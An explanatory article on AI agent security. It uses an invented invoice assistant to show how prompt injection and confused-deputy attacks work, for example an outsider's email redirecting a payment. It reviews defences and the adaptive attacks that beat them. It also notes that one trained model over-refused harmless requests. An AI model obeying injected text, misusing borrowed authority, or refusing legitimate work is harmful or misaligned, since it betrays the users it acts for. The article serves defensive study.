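# Authentication, Authorization, Control and Data in One Channel: A Security Weakness of AI Agents

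## What are the four things that should be kept apart?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out through tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent chooses each step as it searches the mail, reads the results and writes the file.

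Engineers who build systems for many users try to keep four things apart. Authentication is establishing who or what sent a request. Authorization is deciding whether that sender may perform a given action on a given object. The control plane is the path that carries commands and decisions about what a system does, and the data plane is the path that carries the content the system works on. Many agents don't keep these four separate. The user's instructions, the tool descriptions and the text of emails and web pages reach the model as one sequence, and the agent's requests often carry the same login regardless of whose text led to them. An outsider who can get a message into the mailbox can therefore add text to the same sequence that carries the user's instructions. Security researchers call it prompt injection when the model follows such text as an instruction.

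### The four terms

Authentication and authorization sound alike, and programmers shorten both to "auth". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security researchers still cite, defines them separately. To authenticate is to verify the identity of a person, or other party outside the protection system, who makes a request. To authorize is to grant a principal access to certain information. A principal is whatever holds permissions in the system and is accountable for their use, usually a user account. A bank clerk who checks a customer's passport has authenticated the customer, but must still check whether that customer is authorized to draw on a company's account.

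*Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on protecting an organisation's networks, requires a system to answer both questions for each request: how confident it can be of the sender's identity, and whether that confidence is enough for the requested resource. NIST advises against relying on one login for every request that follows. This advice matters for agents because after a user logs in once, the agent may send dozens of requests under that login, some of them prompted by text the user has never seen.

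The other two terms, control and data, come from networking. In *SDN*, a guide to the vocabulary of software-defined networks, Haleplidis (2015) describes the control plane as the functions that tell network devices how to process and forward packets. The forwarding plane, more widely known as the data plane, handles the packets according to those instructions. In a router, the control plane decides which port traffic for a given address leaves by, and the data plane sends the traffic out of that port regardless of what the packets contain.

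The planes can share a wire. Routers usually exchange control messages over the same links as ordinary traffic, as Haleplidis notes, and the forwarding plane then passes those messages to the control plane. Sharing a wire is acceptable as long as the receiving equipment can reliably tell commands from content and identify who issued each command.

| Term | Question it answers | What can happen when the answer is missing or wrong |
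|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Who or what sent this request? | A forged message passes as the supplier's |
| Authorization | May this sender have this action done on this object? | A trainee's login approves a payment of any size |
| Control plane | What should the system do, and by what path do such commands arrive? | A sound made by a caller operates a telephone exchange |
| Data plane | What content is the system working on, and by what path does it arrive? | Text in a document starts to act as a command |

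### The agent loop

The invoice assistant is an invented example of an agent that works for a small firm. It has four tools, which let it read mail, look up suppliers in the firm's records, make payments and send mail. On Friday a user types a request to pay this week's Acme invoice.

Ordinary software around the model first assembles the context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads before it produces its next output. It now holds the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the four tools and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters, in this case a mail search for Acme's invoice. The model cannot run the search itself, so software executes the call and presents the mail service with an access token, a digital credential that stands in for the firm's login. The mail service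 returns the matching messages, and the software adds their full text to the context window. The model then reads the whole sequence again and produces either another tool call or a final answer to the user. The loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

In the invented case, the search returns the invoice that Acme sent on Tuesday and a message from an outsider that gives a new bank account for Acme. A few turns later, the model produces a payment call with an amount and an account number, and the software attaches the token. The payment service finds the token valid and moves the money.

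Authentication took place when the user logged in, and the token carries its result into every later call. The payment service authorized the payment because the token covers payments. Neither check covered where the account number came from. The user's sentence was a command and the two emails were content, but once the software added the emails to the context window, the model's next output depended on everything in the window.

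*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the context window with a process's address space, the memory that an operating system sets aside for one running program and keeps other programs from reaching. The paper examines always-on assistants, such as OpenClaw, that have standing access to a user's files and credentials. In these agents, text from every source shares one context window with no isolation between sources. The paper counts two other faults separately. The content of a document carries the same authority as the user's instruction, and outgoing calls use one shared set of credentials regardless of which source prompted them. An agent could have either fault without the other. Perfectly separating instructions from documents would leave the credentials shared, so the agent could still become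 a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do what a less privileged party asked.

### Older systems with commands and content on one path

Telephone engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. Long-distance exchanges in North America used to signal one another with tones sent over the same circuits as callers' voices. A tone at 2,600 hertz meant that a circuit was idle. Callers could make that tone too, and the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts how John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced it. Flory (1990), in *The great blue box phone frauds*, explains how this led to free calls. The equipment at the far end treated the tone as the end of the call and waited for a new one, while the caller's local exchange received no such signal and kept the connection open, so the caller could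 use it to place another call.

The telephone network did not separate control from data, because voices and commands shared a path, and it did not authenticate commands, because a tone contained no evidence of who had sent it. Schneier writes that AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but that none of this could prevent the whole class of fraud. The lasting repair was common channel interoffice signalling, which put the exchanges' commands on a separate data link. Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, date the first such link to May 1976, between long-distance offices in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. A later version of the idea, Signaling System 7, became a standard in the 1980s.

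Schneier places the separation between the phone and the switch, while the Bell System's own engineers place it between one exchange and another. Callers still dial by sending tones down the line that carries their voice, so some commands stayed on the shared path. But the local exchange can identify which subscriber's line the tones arrived on, and subscribers can use tones only for what they are allowed to do, such as connecting to a number.

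The repair came late. According to Flory, telephone engineers had rejected separate signalling in the 1950s as too expensive and too difficult. They returned to it partly for reasons other than fraud. A companion article in the same journal issue, also titled *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978), attributes the change to the limits of the old systems and the need for faster signalling and far greater capacity.

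Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Programs give commands to many databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written web page that looks up customers by name builds the command by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL. If the visitor typed SQL instead of a name, the database receives and runs a different command from the one the programmer intended. The fix is the prepared statement, or parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure. Only then does the program send the name. Because the structure is already fixed, the database can use the visitor's text only as a value.

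David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes parameterised queries as fixing SQL injection at its root. By its account, researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites but few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and such flaws are now rare in websites.

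The third case is computer memory, which holds both a program's instructions and the data the program receives. In a buffer overflow, a program copies incoming data into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who chose the data carefully could get the processor to run it as instructions. The fix is to mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but never both. Incoming data goes into a writable region, so the processor will not execute it. Christodorescu and colleagues use this rule as their model of a good security mechanism because it always holds, whatever the data contains. For contrast, they ask the reader to imagine a memory defence whose no-execute mark worked only with some probability.

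In these repairs, the signalling link, the database's SQL parser and the processor are each built to handle commands and content differently. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent, because a language model does not inherently distinguish between the two.

### Principles for systems that will have flaws

Security engineers have long assumed that some flaws will survive any design effort. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore offered eight design principles, meant more as warnings than as absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves a careful second look. Three of them matter a good deal for agents.

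Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the permissions the job requires. It doesn't prevent mistakes, but it limits the damage from each one and reduces the number of programs an investigator has to examine afterwards. A token that allows any payment to any account falls far short of the principle. The invoice assistant's design would come close if its token allowed payments only to suppliers already on file, and only up to a set amount.

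Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that this requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request, a requirement that is hard to meet with agents. The payment service can identify the token's owner, but it cannot determine whether the account number in the request came from the user, the supplier records or a stranger's email.

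The third principle, fail-safe defaults, is to allow only what has been explicitly permitted, rather than everything that hasn't been forbidden. A mistake in a list of permitted payees is likely to block a payment, and someone will complain, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden payees lets a payment through, perhaps unnoticed. The same reasoning is an argument against filters that look for suspicious phrases in incoming text. David C is wary of these filters because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways.

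Two further terms concern the parts of a system that do the checking. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Engineers want it small because confidence in it falls as the amount of code grows. The reference monitor is a component that checks every action against a policy before the action happens. James P. Anderson's company introduced the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which required any mechanism implementing it to be tamper-proof, invoked every time, and small enough to analyse and test completely. In NIST's comparable arrangement for networks, one component decides on each request and another enforces the decision. The two communicate over a control plane separate from the data plane that carries application traffic.

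Many agents rely on the model itself to judge whether an action is proper, which puts the model inside the trusted computing base. It meets Anderson's requirements poorly, because outsiders can influence it through the text it reads and it is far too large for anyone to analyse completely. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a monitor that correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. That failure rate would be excellent if errors were random, but attackers can search methodically for the inputs that get through. They think that provable defences relying on such a monitor may be impossible.

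A well-behaved model also cannot compensate for a vulnerability elsewhere in the trusted computing base. Niu and colleagues tested three agent platforms with five language models. Malicious plug-ins, which run inside the agent's runtime with all its privileges, succeeded every time on unhardened configurations, regardless of the model.

Moving the check outside the model raises the problem of where to put it. Some agents work a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A monitor at that level would detect only a click at a certain position on the screen, which is no basis for a useful policy. Christodorescu and colleagues point to a design that instead checks the browser's messages to the web server, where the same click appears as a meaningful request. The invoice assistant is an easier case because its tools already correspond to things the firm cares about. A monitor in front of the payment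 tool can read the payee, the amount and the account.

### Changing the action and changing the value

The outsider's email can harm the firm in two quite different ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

Suppose first that the model follows text in the email as an instruction. The agent then does something the user never requested, such as sending copies of the firm's mail to a stranger or making a second payment. Content has entered the control plane, much as the whistle did on the telephone circuit.

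Suppose instead that the email contains no instruction, only a new account number for Acme. The agent finds the right invoice and makes one payment for the right amount, as the user asked, but the money goes to the outsider. A detector that looks for hidden instructions would find none. Human accounts clerks fall for the same fraud.

The older repairs deal with the first danger much better than with the second. A prepared statement keeps a visitor's text from altering the command, but the database will still store a false account number. Memory protection keeps an attacker's bytes from running, but an overflow can still overwrite a value that the program later uses, such as the one that records whether a user is an administrator. Similarly, an agent that fixed all its steps before opening any mail would not follow the instruction, but it would still pay the wrong account.

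Protection against the false value has to start with its origin. Authentication establishes whether Acme really sent this account number. Authorization determines whether an email may change a supplier's bank details, even if the email is really from Acme. Many firms would not allow this and would insist on a call to a telephone number they already hold.

The two dangers can overlap. If the assistant's task is to pay an invoice at once if it is overdue and otherwise to wait, a false due date is only a value, but it determines what the assistant does next. Also, not every change of course is an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that sets out to summarise one entry in a software project's issue tracker, finds that it depends on another, and summarises both, which is probably what the user would have wanted. They distinguish welcome changes from harmful ones by where the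 text that caused the change came from and how far the change goes. However, the context window is a single sequence of text, so it gives the software no reliable record of where each part came from.

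## Why can a language model not reliably tell instructions from data?

The software that assembles an agent's context window takes each part from a known source. In the invoice assistant, the standing instructions come from the developer's files, the request from the user's keyboard and the emails from the mail service. The software labels the parts by source, but the labels are themselves part of the sequence the model processes, and their effect depends on what the model has learned.

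### From messages to one sequence of tokens

The software starts with a list of messages, each with a role and content. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes the usual roles. The system message contains the developer's instructions and descriptions of the available tools. User messages contain what the user typed, and tool outputs contain what the tools returned, such as the text of an email. The model's own earlier outputs also have a role.

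A chat template then joins these messages into one string, with markers that show where each message begins and what role it has. A tokenizer cuts the string, including the markers, into tokens, which here are short pieces of text, not access tokens. The model reads the whole sequence and calculates a probability for every possible next token.

A language model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model uses the same embedding for a token wherever it occurs. The word "pay" therefore has the same embedding whether the user typed it or an outsider emailed it. The model has to infer from the surrounding tokens, including any markers around the text, whether the word is part of an instruction or part of the data.

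The markers can fail in two ways. First, an email might contain the characters of a marker, and badly written software might turn them into a real marker, so that the rest of the email appears under the user's role. Software can prevent this by enforcing the boundary between roles, much as a database keeps commands and data separate in a prepared statement. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a well-written library keeps every message inside its own role.

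The other failure can happen even when the software has no bugs. The email is in its proper place under the correct label, but the model still follows an instruction in it. The label is just another input to a function with billions of learned parameters. Training can make some outputs more probable than others, but it cannot rule any of them out.

Training does teach models to take role labels into account. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), model providers deliberately train models to favour instructions in the more privileged roles. Ordinary training data has the same effect, because it consists largely of recorded conversations in which the model nearly always obeys the system message. As a result, if text is wrongly labelled with a privileged role, the model becomes more likely to follow any instructions in it.

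### A definition of separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave the problem a formal definition. They treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, which returns a probability distribution over possible outputs. They then take a task *s*, some data *d*, and a probe *x*, which is a short request. The separation score compares the model's output when the probe is in the data with its output when the probe is in the instructions:

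sep(*g*) = average over (*s*, *d*, *x*) of D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

Here D is any measure of how different two distributions are, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. If a model joined its two inputs into one string, that string would be the same in both cases, so the score would be zero. A model that never acted on requests in its data would answer the probe in only one case, so the score would be high.

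Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are too many possible outputs and many providers do not reveal their models' probabilities. The researchers therefore look for a witness, a word that is very likely to appear if the model answers the probe and very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge whether a statement about a product launch is positive or negative, the probe asks for the collective noun for crows, and the witness is "murder".

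The practical score covers only the cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions. It is the share of those cases where the witness does not appear when the probe is in the data. Utility is the share of all cases where the model answers the probe when it is in the instructions. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes placed in the instructions, and 20 of those 80 when they are placed in the data, its utility is 80% and its separation score is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

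The researchers tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on SEP, a set of 9,160 such cases they built. They put the instructions in the system message and the data in the user message. Separation ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Google's Gemma-2B. More capable models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. The researchers suspect that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once, whereas stronger ones do both.

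A prompt that told the model which part was data raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, but GPT-4 still answered hundreds of probes against explicit instructions. Its score may also be inflated because it helped write the test cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, and Llama 2's fell from 83.3% to 16.5%.

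These scores are averages over harmless requests that nobody designed to get through. An attacker needs only one wording that works, so a high average is weak evidence of security.

### Testing agents with AgentDojo

SEP tests single answers, but an agent takes many steps and changes things as it goes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, or standard test, for agents under attack. It simulates an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. One of the 97 user tasks in its first version asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, much like the invoice assistant's job.

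AgentDojo also has 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. It places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in the body of an email. Every user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same environment. The banking environment has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs, and the four environments together have 629. A later version has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

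AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. The other two are measured on pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Ordinary code checks each result by inspecting the simulated environment, for example to see whether money left the account. AgentDojo does not use a language model as the judge because text that misled the agent might mislead the judge too.

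In the original tests, the models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate detector reduced that rate to 8%. More capable models were often easier to attack. A weak model may follow the planted instruction but fail to carry it out, so a low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model resists attacks. The benchmark therefore reports utility alongside the attack success rate.

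### Attempts to train the boundary

Researchers have tried several ways to teach models the distinction. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers give the model a structured query, with the prompt and the data as separate inputs. Their front end puts reserved markers around the two parts and removes anything from the data that could pass for a marker. They also took models that could only continue a text and trained them to follow instructions. The training combined ordinary examples with examples that had an extra instruction in the data, which the correct answer ignored.

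StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack the researchers tried to below 2%, with little or no loss in the quality of the model's answers. Attacks found by automated search succeeded more often. On a Llama model, StruQ cut the success rate of one search method from 97% to 9%, but that of another only from 97% to 58%. The researchers concluded that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

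StruQ has two levels, and the model should ignore every instruction in the lower one. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy has more levels, with developers above users and users above text from tools and web pages. The model should still follow a lower-level instruction if it is consistent with higher-level instructions. For example, if a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, the chatbot should agree to a user's request to speak Spanish but not to a request to become a gardening adviser.

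Wallace and colleagues made two kinds of training example for this. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, put the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level text. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a similar model trained without them. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. Chen, Piet and colleagues report that OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini. Later work has added levels, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets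 out a hierarchy of five.

A newer approach trains a model on pairs of answers. In a method called SecAlign, each input *x* contains the user's task and an injected instruction. The desirable answer *y₊* responds to the user's task and the undesirable answer *y₋* responds to the injected instruction. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(*y₊*|*x*) / π₀(*y₊*|*x*)] − β log[π(*y₋*|*x*) / π₀(*y₋*|*x*)] )

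Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the desirable answer gains probability relative to the undesirable one, but nothing in the formula makes the probability of the undesirable answer zero.

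When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried SecAlign on larger models, they found that the models had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, because the injected instruction in the training examples always came at the end of the data. At the start of an agent's task, the last instruction is the user's request, so a model trained this way could ignore that too. In one AgentDojo task, the trained model responded to the user with an empty message.

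The revised method, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data and takes the sample answers from the model itself rather than an older one. With Llama 3.3 70B, the change in position raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%, while the original model completed 59.8%. The attack success rate was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the original model. On SEP, the model followed 4.0% of the injected requests, down from 99.7% before training.

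The shortcut illustrates a difficulty with all such training. The researchers wanted the model to learn where an instruction came from, but the examples also fitted a simpler rule about the instruction's position. They found this shortcut because it broke ordinary tasks, and one that didn't would be harder to notice.

### Changing how the model represents data

ASIDE changes the model so that it represents instructions and data differently from the start of its calculation. Software labels each token as instruction or data according to where it came from. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the model takes the numbers of the embedding in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The word "pay" therefore has a different embedding in an email than in the user's request. An outsider cannot undo the rotation through the wording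 of an email, because the rotation depends only on where the tokens came from.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues fine-tuned several open models with and without the rotation, using the same ordinary examples, which included no attacks. The rotation raised the SEP separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in utility for most models. It also lowered average attack success on four sets of indirect attacks, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. But on one of the sets, attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded slightly more often with the rotation than without.

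The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the values at each layer of the model. In ordinary models, the classifiers became reliable only after several layers. With the rotation, they were perfect from the start. They also started out perfect with an earlier method, which adds a learned offset to the embeddings instead of rotating them, but the difference between instructions and data faded in later layers and the method gave almost no protection. In another experiment, the researchers gave injected requests the embeddings of instructions, and the model followed them almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the rotation itself causes the improvement.

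Software can attach a label that no outside text can forge, but the model's later layers must learn from examples how to use it, so some attacks still get through. The tests also covered only single exchanges in which the role of each piece of text was clear, whereas an agent's tools return new text at every step.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew how each defence worked and adapted their attacks to it. The attackers included automated search programs with large computing budgets and more than 500 people in an online competition. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for the majority of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

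The table gives the success rates of prompt injection attacks against four defences. The figures are from Nasr and colleagues, except the result for fixed attacks on StruQ, which comes from StruQ's designers.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text in the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
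| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in the data | Below 2% (hand-written attacks) | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers to the user's task | 2% | 96% |

Separate detectors, which screen text before the model acts on it, did little better. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful and did not openly contradict the user, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much ordinary text.

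These figures do not show which defences are stronger, because the tests differed. The StruQ test, for instance, checked only whether the model produced a specified phrase. The study also tested whether attackers could break a defence, not what resources they would need. The search program could see a detector's confidence score, which an outsider emailing the invoice assistant normally could not. But the people in the competition had only limited information and feedback, and together they succeeded in every scenario of a selected set, while automated search succeeded in 69%.

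An outsider can also try again. If each email independently had a 1.9% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeded would be about 85%. This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and AgentDojo's percentage describes different pairs of tasks rather than repeated tries. But with repeated attempts, a success rate that sounds low may still be too high for an agent that makes payments.

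Models have become better at resisting crude attacks. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with blunt commands planted in professional documents, and none worked in 90 trials. When the planted text instead sounded like the rest of the document, it succeeded in 13 of 90 trials. Marking the document as untrusted reduced this to 6. The same marking did not help the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where successes went from 20 to 21. Having a model first rewrite the document in neutral language worked better, reducing successes to 4 for Haiku and 9 for Llama. These numbers are small, and the models are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

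Many of the successful attacks in Pai's tests planted a false conclusion, such as a low risk rating for a fund, rather than an actual instruction, and the agent repeated it. In about two thirds of the successful attacks, the agent's output had the same form as a legitimate answer. These cases resemble the outsider's false account number more than a hidden command, and better separation of instructions from data would not necessarily prevent them.

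### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, traces prompt injection back through SQL injection to the whistle once used to control telephone networks, and proposes the same repair for language models that was used against those earlier attacks. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre starts from the same history but draws a different lesson.

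David C doubts that such a repair will ever exist and thinks the comparison is dangerous because it encourages developers to expect one. A language model processes all its text in the same way, to predict the next token. In his view, training, marking and detection all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

The disagreement is about what happens after the interface. A database that uses a prepared statement receives the command and the value separately and keeps them apart. StruQ's front end also receives the prompt and the data separately, but it then joins them, and the model calculates each word of its output from both. The model can hardly avoid this, because a useful summary of an email has to depend on what the email says.

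ASIDE weakens part of David C's argument by showing that a model can carry a distinction between instructions and data from its first layer onwards. The lack of one is therefore a feature of current designs, not of next-token prediction itself. But ASIDE does not provide the guarantee that a database does. The adaptive attacks also support the practical warning, because they showed that defences that had looked nearly complete were not. Experiments can show that particular methods fall short, but as Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge about their own results, they cannot prove that a complete fix is impossible.

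David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but some risk will remain with a language model, so they should limit the damage a confused model can do and avoid using one where the remaining risk is unacceptable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model.

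### Whether strict separation is the right goal

Some researchers argue that a model that never followed instructions in outside text would make a poor agent. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's description is an outside instruction, since the agent learns from it how to use the tool. The same is true of skills, which are packages of instructions that users add to an agent. Users also leave details out of their requests and expect the agent to find them. In one AgentDojo task, for example, the agent has to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment accordingly.

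The newer benchmark *AgentDyn* (2026) has 60 open-ended tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life, in which some third-party text contains helpful instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts these tasks by how much the user left unsaid. In 18 tasks the user specified everything, in 30 the user left open some detail of an action, and in 12 the user left open the action itself. Because *AgentDyn* deliberately uses open-ended tasks, these proportions are weak evidence about everyday use. *AgentDyn* also tested ten leading defences and found that almost all either let through too many attacks or blocked too much legitimate work.

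The instruction hierarchy is meant to let a model follow helpful instructions from lower levels. Wallace and colleagues accept that a model could avoid prompt injection by never following lower-level instructions, but say that this would badly damage its ability to follow instructions. Yet they trained the model to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results, and left a finer rule for later work.

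The SEP test's probes are unrelated to the task, so a model could get a perfect score and still follow directions in a document when the user's request calls for them. But relevance is a poor guide to safety, because an outsider can write text that fits the task.

Suppose the invoice assistant receives two emails. Acme's real invoice asks the firm to quote a reference number with the payment, which the user would want the assistant to do. The outsider's email asks for payment to a new account. Both requests concern the payment, and each affects one field of the same tool call. An assistant that ignored every request in an email would leave out the reference number, and one that followed every request would pay the outsider. The assistant should follow only the first request, because the firm lets suppliers choose their own reference numbers but does not let anyone change bank details by email.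 The model cannot reliably work out these permissions from the wording of the two emails or from the label they share.

Web browsers face a similar problem with code, because a web page can load scripts from other sites while someone is using it. The browser tracks the address each script came from and restricts what the script can reach. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents lack both protections. The source of an instruction is hard to establish, and limits on what it can do are either missing or, as with the instruction hierarchy, likely to hold but not guaranteed.

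*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that an authorised person should set the agent's permissions and that outside content should never be able to extend them. A document could still influence how the agent does its work. Acme's invoice could supply the reference number, but an email asking for payment to a new bank account could not change where the money went, even if the model treated the request as genuine.

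## Whose authority does an agent use when it acts?

The invoice assistant's token identifies the firm's login, but not who supplied the account number in a payment. Programs were using their own permissions to carry out other people's requests long before AI agents did.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.

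Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. The company also kept its billing records there, in a file called BILL.

One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX. It could, so the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

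Better authentication would not have prevented this, because the operating system correctly identified the program making the request. The engineers had also intended the compiler to have write access to SYSX, because it had to record its statistics there. But the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file, not whether the customer could. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own license and the customer who ran it, and it had no way to specify which to use for each file.

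Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some people were entitled to write there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. In Hardy's view, the code was correct at first and became wrong when the engineers granted the license, and they could have noticed this only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

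Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could open the debugging file under the customer's authority, and an attempt to open BILL under that authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and permissions covered more than files. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name an object and grant the right to use it.

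### Ambient authority

The compiler's license is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that applies to whatever a program names, without any indication of whom the program is acting for. The program names an object and an operation, and the system checks whether the program or its account may perform that operation on the object. Most operating systems work this way, so a program can usually open any file that the user who started it can open. Because the name itself carries no permission, a person with few rights can pass a name to a program with many, and the system will apply the program's rights to it, even though nobody decided to transfer them.

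Web browsers have had the same problem. After a user logs in to a bank, the browser attaches a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the login, to its requests to the bank. A hostile page open in the same browser could make it send the bank another request with the same cookie attached. The bank would recognise the user correctly but do something the user had not asked for. Many sites now put in their forms a secret value that other pages cannot read, so they can check where a request came from as well as whose login it carries.

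The invoice assistant's token resembles the compiler's license. It permits payments from the firm's account to any account number in the call. The outsider has no right to move the firm's money, but can email an account number that the assistant may then use in a payment under the firm's authority. Tymshare's repair would work in principle, because a payment made under the outsider's own authority would fail. But the software cannot reliably identify which payments should be made under that authority.

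An agent differs from Hardy's compiler in how it chooses its actions. The compiler followed its code exactly, so a customer could choose the name of one file but could not make it delete files or send them to somebody. An engineer could have listed every place where the compiler opened a file and worked out whose authority it should use there. Nobody can make such a list for an agent, because the model chooses its calls as it runs, and text in an email can redirect it to a different task. Letting the model choose which authority to use would not help much, because an outsider's text could influence that choice too.

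### Borrowed logins, service accounts and shared credentials

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to give it the user's own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, calls this a common pattern and compares it to sharing a password. Running an agent on the user's computer under the user's account has much the same effect. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a security blog post, describes an agent exporting a customer list at two in the morning because of text on a web page. The logs show an authorized employee running an ordinary export.

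When an agent uses a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, the log shows that the agent acted but may not show for whom. An account that serves many users also needs enough permissions for all of them. A trainee could therefore get the agent to do something the trainee isn't permitted to do, which makes the agent a confused deputy even though no outsider is involved.

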